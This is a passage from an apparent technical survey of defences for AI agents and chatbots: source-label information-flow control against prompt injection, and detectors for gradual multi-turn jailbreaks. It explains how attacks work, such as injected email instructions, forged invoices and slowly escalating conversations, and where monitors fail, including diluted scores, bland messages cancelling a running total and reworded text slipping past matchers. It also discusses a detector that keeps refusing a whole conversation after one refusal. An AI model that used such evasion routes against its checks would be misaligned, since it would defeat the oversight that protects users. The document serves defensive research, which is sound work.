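One rule for tracking sources is that a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input. If 1 means trusted and 0 untrusted, a summary of the user's request (1) and a stranger's email (0) has trust 0, however sensible it looks. *APPA* (2026) states the rule this way for the system it describes, and notes that trust can only stay the same or fall as a run continues. Passing text through a language model doesn't restore trust. In *SPA* (2026), the result also inherits the label of whatever decided that the step should run, so an action that happens only if an email contains the word "urgent" is as untrusted as the email.

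Under a similar rule for secrecy, the people allowed to read a result are those allowed to read all of its inputs. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

If applied naively, the first rule soon stops an agent from doing anything, because everything it does after reading one outside email depends on untrusted text. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern as a way round this. One model plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that can't call any tools.

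CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops this idea. Its planning model turns the user's request into a program before receiving any data, and a special interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks each tool call. The planner needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the tool descriptions in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench, lacked this information, and that CaMeL couldn't do useful work until it was added.

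*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planner work one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to the quarantined model. It can also read the variable's contents, but from then on its decisions count as untrusted.

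### Paying an emailed invoice

Suppose a user asks her assistant to pay the invoice that a printing firm emailed yesterday. A design like FIDES, with a strict rule for payments, would handle the request as follows.

1. The application labels her request as trusted. The planner reads it and calls the email search.
2. The application labels the email as untrusted and stores it in a variable.
3. The quarantined model extracts the account number and the amount. Both inherit the email's label.
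4. The planner proposes a bank transfer with these two values. The decision to make a transfer is trusted because it depends only on her request, but the payee is untrusted.
5. The payment rule requires a trusted payee, so the application holds the transfer and asks her to confirm the account and the amount.

The application holds the payment whether or not the email is malicious. If the email also contains a planted instruction to forward customer records, that instruction never reaches the model that can call tools. If the email is a forged invoice with the thief's account number, it may contain no instruction to the assistant. An injection detector would then find nothing, but the label would still stop the payment.

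The rule also requires the user to confirm every legitimate invoice. If her company pays 500 invoices a month and one is forged, the rule flags the forgery but also interrupts 499 legitimate payments, which gives it a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 0.2%. At a minute each, the confirmations take a little over eight hours a month. That may be worth it to avoid paying a thief, but only if she checks the account number against a source other than the email.

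A register of known suppliers would remove most of the confirmations. The account number would come from the company's own records, and the email would only determine which supplier to pay. FIDES records how much information an untrusted answer can carry. A choice from a fixed list carries far less than free text, so a developer can decide to let it through. With 200 suppliers, the choice conveys at most 7.6 bits (log₂ 200). A forged email could still cause a payment to the wrong supplier or for the wrong amount, but it couldn't add the thief's account to the list.

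### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces. For the attack test, they paired each user task with every attack goal in the same workplace. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks the agent completed in a separate run without attacks. The middle row shows an ordinary agent with labels and checks but no way to keep untrusted text away from the planner.

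| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES lowers the average share of completed tasks across the four workplaces from 84% to 50%. The drop is smaller with better planners. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with variables.

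The zeros are less impressive because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which guaranteed that the labels were right. The result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are correct, but a developer of a real application doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES, all in Slack. The researchers inspected such cases and decided that they weren't real breaches, for instance because the rules allowed the message or because the attack had only altered some text. The quarantined model can still be fooled into writing a false summary, since FIDES limits what the agent does but doesn't ensure that its answers are true.

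In many of the lost banking tasks, FIDES applied the rule correctly. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment, and FIDES refused. One AgentDojo task resembles the invoice example because the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that this task is flawed because the planted text overwrote the payment details. No defence could complete the task during that attack, so figures for usefulness under attack understate what a defence can do on it.

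CaMeL seems to have a similar drawback. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's security checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. The paper also shows that CaMeL's tracking can miss leaks. Suppose a program changes a variable only when a customer's balance is low. If the variable stays unchanged, the balance must be high, but CaMeL raises labels only on the lines that run, so it still treats the unchanged variable as public and can leak the secret. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a language whose rules they verified with a proof checker. It resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs of the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks.

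PACE, a system from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), adds a record of what the user authorised. It reads only the user's own channel and turns the request into a list of permitted effects, with limits on things like the target and the budget. Just before each tool call runs, one check traces whether untrusted or secret data could have influenced it, and another compares the call's effects with the list. In the version they tested, the second check can release a call that the first one blocked.

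They ran PACE and several rivals on eight benchmarks with three models. The table shows the AgentDojo results. Each cell gives the success rate of the most successful group of attacks, then the share of tasks completed.

| Model | Undefended | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48%, 63% | 0.3%, 35% | 0%, 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8%, 76% | 28%, 60% | 5%, 75% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100%, 74% | 36%, 57% | 8%, 72% |

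PACE appears to avoid most of the drop in task completion that such defences usually cause. But the comparison with rival systems needs caution, because the researchers ran those systems themselves. When they tested FIDES with the Qwen model on the web-agent benchmark WASP, 40% of attacks succeeded, compared with 19% without a defence, and the agent completed no tasks. These results suggest FIDES was not set up as its designers intended. With gpt-5.6-luna, 31% of one set of attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark still succeeded against PACE. The formal guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE that Li and colleagues didn't test.

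Their component tests, run only with Qwen on a smaller set of cases, are more informative. On AgentDojo, tracing influence alone stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 77% when undefended. Checking against the user's authority alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 65%. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, the agent completed no tasks with tracing alone. The full system completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent on this smaller set, though it had come within three percentage points of the undefended agent on the whole benchmark. On this evidence, checking against what the user asked for helps more than tracing where the data came from.

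Li and colleagues also used a program to search for attacks that would get past PACE. It found none in 30 cases, compared with 21 when there was no defence. In all 30, the attacker wanted something the user hadn't authorised. A forged invoice is harder to stop because the user did authorise a payment, and the request doesn't say which account it should go to.

### Limits of source labels, and some replies

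A jailbreak typed by the user has a valid source label. Zhang and colleagues report that no jailbreaks succeeded against their three larger models, but they had placed the jailbreak text in ring 3, as if it had come from an outside document. A real user's jailbreak would arrive in ring 2, which the network doesn't suppress. An instruction hierarchy offers more protection, since the developer's rules outrank the user's requests. But to apply the ranking, the model has to understand what a request means well enough to recognise that it conflicts with the rules, and clever wording can hide the conflict.

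Labels also spread to later content. In the FIDES test, the agent with labels and checks but no hiding completed 20% of the Slack tasks, down from 93%, largely because one untrusted message made everything after it untrusted. Finer labels help, such as one for each email field or website. Selective label propagation also helps, by giving a result only the labels of the inputs that affected it. In a version by Siddiqui and colleagues, as described by Costa and colleagues, the system works out which messages influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from those alone. This is fairly safe because the messages left out can't directly shape the new answer. A related system, RTBAS, estimates influence from the model's attention or uses a language model to judge it, and a wrong estimate can give untrusted text a trusted label.

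Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a document. A programmer may ask an agent to install a library by following the steps on the project's website, and the label rule would block all of them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a digital signature could justify a more permissive rule for some text, such as documentation signed by its publisher or code from an authenticated maintainer. A signature proves who wrote the text but not that the text is harmless, and somebody may have stolen the maintainer's account. The risk grows with the user's reliance on the document. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, found that attacks generally succeed more often when the user leaves more for the agent to decide.

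Influence through a model's reasoning is the hardest to follow. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways to lose track of it:

- The model paraphrases an untrusted text, so no string from the original survives.
- The text changes which tool the model chooses without appearing in the call.
- The agent saves the text in its memory and uses it days later, after the label has gone.

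The label rule deals with the first two by assuming that anything the model has read may have influenced it, which is why labels spread. The application has to store the label with the memory to deal with the third.

Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, tries to measure the influence instead. It compares texts by meaning, and to test whether a web page caused an action, it replaces the page with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have acted. On 400 scenarios they wrote, 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 94% of the real ones. Its F1 score was 0.93, against 0.52 for FIDES, though the comparison isn't quite fair to FIDES, which is meant to block actions, not explain them. NeuroTaint works from logs, so it identifies the cause only after the action. Neither system had been peer reviewed when Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *From Agent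 Traces to Trust*. They also point out that a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. Even a perfect trace would therefore show only that the email affected the payment, and somebody would still have to decide whether it should have.

The person asked to confirm an action is usually the user. Confirmation is the standard response to all these problems except the jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, and it works only if she reads what she approves. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and after 499 legitimate invoices few people will look closely at the next one. Confirmations should therefore be rare and show the account number, where it came from and whether it differs from last time. Costa and colleagues also mention that developers could let an injection detector raise a document's label from untrusted to trusted. This would reduce the number of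 confirmations, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the detector.

### The six test items with source labels

The entries below are predictions based on the results above. "Resisted" means that the model carries on with its proper task, since a model that ranks sources doesn't flag attacks.

| Item | Right result | Detector with labels | Model that ranks sources | Information-flow control |
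|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock override | Flag | Flagged | Probably resisted | Missed |
| Reworded override | Flag | Depends on the classifier | Probably resisted | Missed |
| Researcher's question | Pass | Depends on the classifier | Probably answered | Passed |
| Emailed instruction | Flag | Probably flagged | Probably resisted | Blocked |
| Password confirmation | Pass | Passed if the training data are balanced | Passed | Passed |
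| Slow conversation | Flag | Missed | Probably missed | Missed |

Of the three, only information-flow control can guarantee the right result for the emailed instruction, if the application labelled the email correctly and checks every tool that can send data out. It also lets the researcher quote any override, because the wording doesn't matter. For the same reason, it doesn't stop a user who types an override himself.

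The two-word password confirmation from the bank's own system is harmless and passes, but it can still restrict everything the agent does next if the developer marks all tool outputs as untrusted. A fixed status message that no outsider can edit should be labeled trusted.

In the slow conversation, every message comes from the same authorised user, so the harmless first question and the forbidden request at the end have the same label.

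## Judging the conversation instead of the single message

Every detector described so far misses attacks in which a user leads the model towards something forbidden over many harmless-looking messages. To catch these attacks, a detector needs session context, meaning the earlier turns of the conversation. Researchers disagree about how much of that context a detector should read, and some of their results conflict.

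### Why every message can pass

Suppose a man asks a company's AI assistant which floor a colleague works on. Over the next few messages he asks when she usually leaves, what car she drives and where she parks. Together, the answers would let him follow her home, but a detector that scores each message alone lets all the questions through, because a new employee could have an innocent reason for asking any one of them.

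Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure with two scores. Let *g*(*i*) be the risk of turn *i* on its own, and *G*(*i*) its risk given everything that came before. A harmful conversation fits the definition if

max *g*(*i*) < τ and max *G*(*i*) ≥ θ

where τ and θ are the thresholds for the two scores. No turn looks dangerous alone, but at least one does in context. Whether a conversation fits depends on the detector that supplies *g*, so a better single-message classifier makes the problem smaller. Other examples in the same paper are a refused request that the user keeps reframing until the model gives way, and false rules that the user plants early so that later answers rely on them.

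One way to use the history with little computation is to track the worst message in it. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes software for directing requests to different models, scores each user message by how much closer it is to known jailbreaks than to harmless text, and uses the highest score so far. This assumes that at least one of the attacker's messages looks adversarial, which the definition above rules out.

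Checking each message separately works much better against some multi-turn attacks than others. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a single-message defence called PROACT to every turn of two automated attacks on a small Qwen model. Tempest's success rate fell from 84–90% to about 3%. X-Teaming, in which several models plan the conversation together, still succeeded in 64–67% of attempts.

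### Scoring the accumulated text

The most direct method is to join the messages so far and score them as one text. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested this with a detector built on embeddings. They first retrained the embedding network so that harmful texts landed near each other and away from harmless ones. Then they grouped each class into clusters and kept the centres, called prototypes. A new text gets a score from its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*ₕ, and to the nearest benign one, *d*_b:

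score = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / (exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*_b/*T*))

*T* controls how sharply the score changes between the two. Qiu and Li replayed 896 conversations turn by turn and counted a conversation as blocked if the detector flagged it at any turn.

| Text scored at each turn | Accuracy | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 77.2% | 6.3% | 51.2% |
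| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 4.2% | 22.0% |

These percentages imply that adding history cut false alarms from 168 to 72 and missed attacks from 36 to 24. A logistic regression on the same embeddings flagged every conversation, with or without history, so it missed no attacks, and its accuracy of 63.4% equals the share of attacks in the test.

The test data probably favour using the conversation history. The attackers replace words according to a cipher and spread the instructions over several turns, so a single message is often a meaningless fragment. Qiu and Li also set the threshold on complete prompts, and accumulated messages resemble these more closely than fragments do. The 22% is still high, although almost half of the harmless conversations deliberately contain toxic vocabulary.

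*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for a different kind of detector, GradSafe. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would need to change to make that reply more likely. It then measures how closely the gradient's direction matches the one typical of harmful prompts. The researchers scored single user messages, windows of several messages and the whole user history, always taking the highest score in the conversation. They compared 537 human-written attacks with 2,000 real conversations of similar length. The cells show the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance level.

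| Text scored | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Windows of three messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user messages together | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

With Llama, adding history made the detector worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the harmless messages in a window pull the gradient away from the harmful direction. That doesn't explain the results with Qwen, where the full history did slightly better than single messages, though nothing worked well.

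The middle column is more worrying. Crescendo is an automated attack that escalates gradually from innocent questions, and the detector tended to score its successful conversations below ordinary ones. Length may explain part of this, because the Crescendo conversations averaged three user messages, while 63% of the harmless ones had at least four and so more chances of a high score. But it can't explain much of the 0.32 for the full history, where each conversation gets only one score. The attackers' messages were polite and formal, and the harmful content appeared mainly in the model's answers, which this detector doesn't process.

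*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that history does help when a detector reads the model's activations. The full conversation separated attacks from harmless conversations best, and the separation grew in later turns. Removing the history or merging the conversation into a single user message generally weakened the separation. Sheta and colleagues did something similar to merging when they joined the user's messages into one input without the answers, which may explain some of the disagreement. A developer who accumulates text should therefore keep the turns in their original format, including the answers, and test the result on the model in question.

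A language model can also judge the whole transcript, provided its instructions define escalation. The scoring rules in *TRACE* (2026) forbid raising the score merely because a topic is sensitive, or lowering it because the user calls the request academic or fictional. A conversation reaches the middle of the five-point scale when its turns together reveal a harmful direction that no single turn would suggest, even if the latest question is safe to answer.

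### A running score over five turns

A detector can also score each turn separately and add up the evidence. *SafeDream* (2026) uses the cumulative sum, a method from the 1950s for noticing when a process has changed. It converts the risk *r* of each turn into log-odds, log(*r*/(1 − *r*)), and subtracts κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The running total *C* after turn *t* is

*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + log-odds(*t*) − κ)

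The total *C* starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a long harmless opening doesn't offset suspicious messages later. The detector raises an alarm when *C* reaches a fixed level.

Here are two invented conversations with an alarm level of 5 and κ = −2, which corresponds to a typical harmless score of about 0.12.

| Turn | Slow attack: score | Slow attack: total | Harmless: score | Harmless: total |
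|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.99 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3.79 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 5.59 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

At turn 3 of the attack, for example, the log-odds are −0.62, which is 1.38 above the baseline, so the total rises from 0.61 to 1.99. The alarm sounds at turn 5. The highest single score is 0.45 in both conversations, so a single-message threshold of 0.5 would flag neither, and a rule based only on the highest score couldn't distinguish them.

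*SafeDream* notes that the cumulative sum is provably the fastest detection method for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and switch at some point from one known distribution to another, but attackers have no reason to send messages that fit these assumptions. In the example, five bland messages scoring 0.08 each would cancel out one message scoring 0.45. The total also stays near zero if every message in an attack scores like ordinary conversation, as in the Crescendo results above.

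THRD adds history to the current score in a different way. A language model rates the current turn *R* from 1 to 5, and two further checks judge whether the conversation was heading somewhere harmful and whether the model's last answer might help. The score is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × Ω

where Ω combines the two checks. At *R* = 1 the history counts in full, and at *R* = 5 it doesn't count at all, because the current message is bad enough by itself. The system adds a penalty if *F* has not fallen over three turns. Depending on the result, the model answers normally, answers under extra safety instructions or refuses.

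THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate against the Qwen model from 98–100% to 1–4%. In more than 70% of the attacks that THRD refused, the first refusal came at turn 2 or later. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose only from 9.6% to 12.4%. Ma and colleagues trace most of these mistaken refusals to trigger words in single messages, such as "kill" in a question about ending a computer process.

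But XSTest consists of single prompts, so it can't measure the effect of THRD's most disruptive rule, which refuses every message after the first refusal, regardless of content. Somebody who asks about killing a process in the third message of an afternoon's work could lose the rest of the conversation.

### Encoding turns separately and combining them

The running total reduces each turn to a number and discards its content. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchical detector that keeps more of that content. It encodes each turn separately, up to 256 tokens at a time, and produces one summary embedding per turn. A second, smaller network then processes the summaries in order, with labels for user and model, and can also attend to individual words in any turn.

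Encoding each turn separately saves a lot of computation. An ordinary encoder compares every token with every other, so a conversation of 24 full turns of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens, needs 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Separate encoding needs 24 × 256², or 1.6 million, plus a little for the second network.

In a test with 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations, for an F1 of 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, caught 78.3% of the attacks and flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations. When the researchers replaced the second network with a plain average of the turn embeddings, detection fell to 75.6% and false alarms rose to 4.6%. Both versions used the same encoder, so this is their best evidence that the relation between turns matters.

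All four authors work for Zscaler, a security company, so they have a commercial interest in the result. About 81% of the harmless conversations in their test come from four collections that also supplied training data, although they call the test out-of-distribution. More than half of the attacks are synthetic and follow strategies that appear in the training set. Hu and colleagues removed conversations whose openings or endings exactly matched the training data, which prevents the detector from relying on memorised conversations, but it could still benefit from familiarity with their style.

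Mishra and colleagues found that counting turns was enough for a perfect score on CoSafe, an older benchmark, because every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one. In their own benchmark, they gave attacks and harmless conversations the same length. A fixed formula combining three hand-designed signals then reached an area under the ROC curve of only about 0.60. A network trained on that kind of data scored 0.92 on human-written attacks, but Qwen3Guard, a small open model that reads the whole transcript, scored 0.997. Those attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so both scores may be too high. Still, a developer should try an existing guard model on the full transcript before building anything more elaborate.

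### Checking the dialogue against written rules

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces a trained model's verdict with ten explicit rules. The system uses 52 text matchers to establish 15 kinds of fact about each turn, such as whether the user has stated a harmful objective or the model has given procedural detail. Each rule forbids a combination of these facts. Four rules cover a single exchange, and six cover two consecutive exchanges. One of the six is broken when the user pursues a harmful objective in one turn and asks the model to continue in the next, and the model's answer contains substantive, specific help.

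A small state machine checks each rule. It detects the first half of the pattern, stores it for one turn, and raises an alarm if the second half follows. For longer gaps, the system records facts about the history, such as an objective the user set earlier. Each alarm includes the rule, the turns and the matching words, so a reviewer can check it by hand.

| Test set | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Extra attacks caught by the two-turn rules | Extra false alarms |
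|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 184 | 5 |

The two-turn rules catch many additional attacks and add few false alarms. But the four single-exchange rules already catch about 97%, 88% and 80% of the attacks, though some of these rules may rely on facts recorded earlier. A detector that reads the answer as well as the request can therefore catch most of these "multi-turn" attacks from a single exchange. Four guard models that judged each exchange separately caught only between 9% and 63% of the attacks in the Chinese test.

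SpecGuard processed a turn in 14 milliseconds on average, using four processes on an ordinary Apple chip. Its weak point is the first step, in which matchers extract facts from the text. The formal proofs guarantee that the rules follow correctly from those facts, but not that the facts are right, and attackers can reword a message to avoid a matcher just as they can avoid a keyword list. Li and colleagues wrote the matchers with the help of three other datasets and finalized them before the test. Results this good from hand-written patterns still need to be confirmed on deliberately reworded attacks. The patterns also cover only Chinese and English. The 1,364 adversarial Italian dialogues published in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) could help developers test detectors in a third language.

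### How false alarms add up

If any flagged turn stops the conversation, a harmless user has to pass the detector at every turn. With a false-positive rate *f* per turn and independent errors, the chance that a harmless conversation of *n* turns gets stopped is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| False-positive rate per turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

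A detector with a seemingly acceptable false positive rate of about 1% per turn would stop nearly one in five harmless 20-turn conversations. To lower that share to about 1%, the developer has to cut the rate per turn to 0.05%.

False alarms aren't independent, because a user who triggers the detector once is likely to keep using the same vocabulary. If the false alarms overlapped completely, a 1% rate per turn would stop only 1% of conversations, so the true figure for 20 turns probably lies between 1% and 18%, the figure for independent false alarms. But overlap also means that the same people get stopped repeatedly. Accumulated text increases the overlap, since a phrase that caused a false alarm at turn 3 is still in the input at turn 4.

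The problem also affects published rates for whole conversations. Hu and colleagues' 2.8% comes from one verdict per conversation. A developer who runs the Hu detector after every message, to stop an attack in progress, gives it many more chances to be wrong.

### Harmless conversations that look like escalation

Ordinary users also escalate during a conversation. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find hostility in chatbot conversations. In conversations with at least twelve user turns, insults and threats rose from 0.53% of messages at turn 2 to 1.25% at turn 12, which looks like mounting frustration. Attempts to override the model's rules, together with demands, were most common in the first message. A running score that counts angry language will therefore also rise when the only problem is that the assistant is performing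 badly.

Legitimate evaluation work is harder to distinguish from an attack. In the five-turn example, a penetration tester whose messages each score 0.45 would reach the alarm level at the third message. Zscaler's test set includes 190 harmless discussions of penetration testing and attack methods. The overall false-positive rate of 2.8% amounts to about 230 false alarms, so the detector could have flagged all 190 and still had that overall rate. A developer with technical users should measure the false-positive rate for such conversations separately.

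Some testers also escalate on purpose to find the turn at which their own system fails. Like the test author who attacks her own chatbot, they need a verified account.

For everybody else, the response to a high score can be gradual. Mishra and colleagues suggest a warning, extra friction, an entry in an audit log or a switch to a stricter policy. A running score often rises over several turns before it sets off the alarm, so the developer can trigger a mild response at a lower score. Permanent refusal makes sense only if a wrongly stopped user can easily appeal or start again, but an attacker can then do the same.

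### Long histories, changes of topic and privacy

Every method loses some information about the conversation. Zscaler's detector keeps only the last 24 turns, so its input excludes anything an attacker established earlier, although the protected model may still be able to read it. Test conversations had up to 102 turns. A running total can cover a conversation of any length in a single number, but after enough bland messages it no longer reflects the earlier ones. The best compromise is probably to keep recent turns in full and a short record of earlier objectives, much as SpecGuard does.

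Changes of topic are a poor sign of an attack. Mishra and colleagues combine several signals, including semantic drift, which is the distance between the conversation and the purpose the user stated at the start. A person who moves from a recipe to a tax return drifts far but does nothing wrong, while a chemistry student and an attacker may both stay close to the subject. A new topic also shouldn't reset the score to zero, because an attacker could then change the subject briefly and come back.

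Keeping history also reduces users' privacy. Within one conversation the added loss can be small, because the application usually has to keep the earlier turns for the model to answer. The loss grows when a developer stores the conversation for longer or links several conversations to catch an attacker who spreads a request across them. Linking requires a stable identity for each user, and it puts months of harmless questions about health, money or work into security records.

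Mishra and colleagues' system also tries to detect a user who is assembling a profile of someone. It does this by building a graph of the people, places and other details mentioned so far, weighted by sensitivity, but that graph is itself a profile. A developer can reduce the privacy risk by storing scores instead of text and deleting them when the session ends, though a reviewer then has no text to check when a user complains. Keeping the text only for flagged conversations, with a fixed deletion date, seems a reasonable compromise.

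### The six test items with session context

The entries below are expectations based on the results above, assuming that each detector, like most of these systems, reads the user's messages and the model's answers but not tool outputs.

| Item | Right result | Accumulated text | Running score | Hierarchical detector | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock override | Flag | Probably flagged | Flagged if its own score is high | Probably flagged | Missed unless harmful help follows |
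| Reworded override | Flag | Depends on the classifier | Depends on its own score | Probably flagged | Probably missed |
| Researcher's question | Pass | Depends on the classifier | Passed if its own score is moderate | Uncertain | Probably passed |
| Emailed instruction | Flag | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Password confirmation | Pass | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Slow conversation | Flag | Probably flagged | Flagged if the scores rise | Probably flagged | Flagged once the model gives specific help |

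These detectors treat the two tool outputs the same only because they don't process either one. If a developer adds tool outputs as turns, the emailed instruction may trigger an alarm, but so may the password confirmation. An agent that makes 50 tool calls also gives the detector 50 more chances to make an error.

When an attack builds slowly over a conversation, the right turn to flag depends on what the model has already revealed. A detector that flags the conversation at turn 2 has little evidence and will stop many harmless users, but one that waits for proof may act only after the model has written the forbidden answer. SpecGuard holds each answer in a buffer until the rules have cleared it, so even a late alarm comes before the user can read that answer.

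## Checking the output independently and combining the checks

SpecGuard can stop a slow attack even at a late turn because it checks each answer before the user sees it. An output check is any separate component that evaluates the model's answer or proposed action before it takes effect. It has a large advantage over detectors that read requests, because an attacker can ask for weapon instructions in countless ways, but the jailbreak succeeds only if the instructions appear in the answer.

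### Checks on answers and checks on actions

A check on an answer compares it with a policy that is usually the same for every user. An output-only check uses the answer alone, while an exchange classifier also uses the input that produced it. This helps when the answer makes sense only in light of the request.

A check on an action has to determine whether a tool call serves the user's task. If the employee asked only for a delivery date, a call that forwards customer records is suspicious. No general policy forbids forwarding them, so the check can flag the call only by comparing it with her request, as PACE does. The check works better if it is also given the source of each argument.

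Some action checks receive only the text of the proposed action, without the request that led to it. Yang (2026) tested such checks in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. They can stop an action that is dangerous in itself, such as publishing a password, but they can't distinguish a deletion the user ordered from the same deletion ordered in a stranger's email.

A check on an answer can run while the model is still writing and cut the answer off, though the user keeps any text already shown. A check on an action has to finish before the call runs, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

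### What independence requires

An output check adds protection only if it can be right when the model is wrong. It should therefore run on a separate model, since a model that an attacker has manipulated may approve its own output. Even with separate models, real independence is hard to achieve. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, and may then fail together.

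The check also has to be a separate decision, with its own instructions. It should judge the answer or call without seeing the model's justification, and ordinary code should enforce the verdict. This helps considerably even when the same model does the checking, since the models in the BrowseSafe++ tests usually recognised the injections that they had followed as agents.

An attack can also manipulate a language-model judge that reads it. A developer can reduce this risk by giving an action judge the user's request, the proposed call and the source labels, but not the email that led to the call. The judge then has less information, and the call's arguments may still contain the attacker's words. Persuasive text has no effect on a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted recipients, but an attacker who knows the rule can look for an action it doesn't cover.

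A separate model with its own instructions may still miss the same attacks as the component it is meant to back up. How much that matters depends on how the system combines their verdicts.

### The arithmetic of combining two checks

Suppose one check catches 80% of attacks and another catches 70%, and each flags 1% of harmless items. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past both with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so a system that flags an item when either check flags it catches 94% of attacks. The false-positive rate rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, because a harmless item has to pass both checks. A system can instead flag an item only when both checks flag it. The last column assumes 100 attacks per million items.

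| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% check alone | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 70% check alone | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Flag if either fires | 94% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| Flag only if both fire | 56% | 0.01% | 36% |

Flagging on either check catches more attacks but lowers precision. Requiring both makes the alarms far more believable and misses 44% of attacks.

Errors are rarely independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks that read the same input. If they miss attacks at rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

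P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

With the values above, the square root is 0.183. A correlation of 0.3 raises the share of attacks that get past both checks from 6% to 11.5%, so the pair catches 88.5%. At 0.5 it catches 84.8%. The highest possible correlation is 0.76, at which every attack the better check misses also gets past the other. The pair then catches 80%, the same as the better check alone. It may still raise more false alarms, because checks that miss the same attacks don't necessarily flag the same harmless items.

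### Whether real checks fail together

Yang measured this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. One gate used a set of 174 patterns, and the others used language models as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

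The patterns and the judge failed almost independently, while the two judges missed many of the same actions. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*

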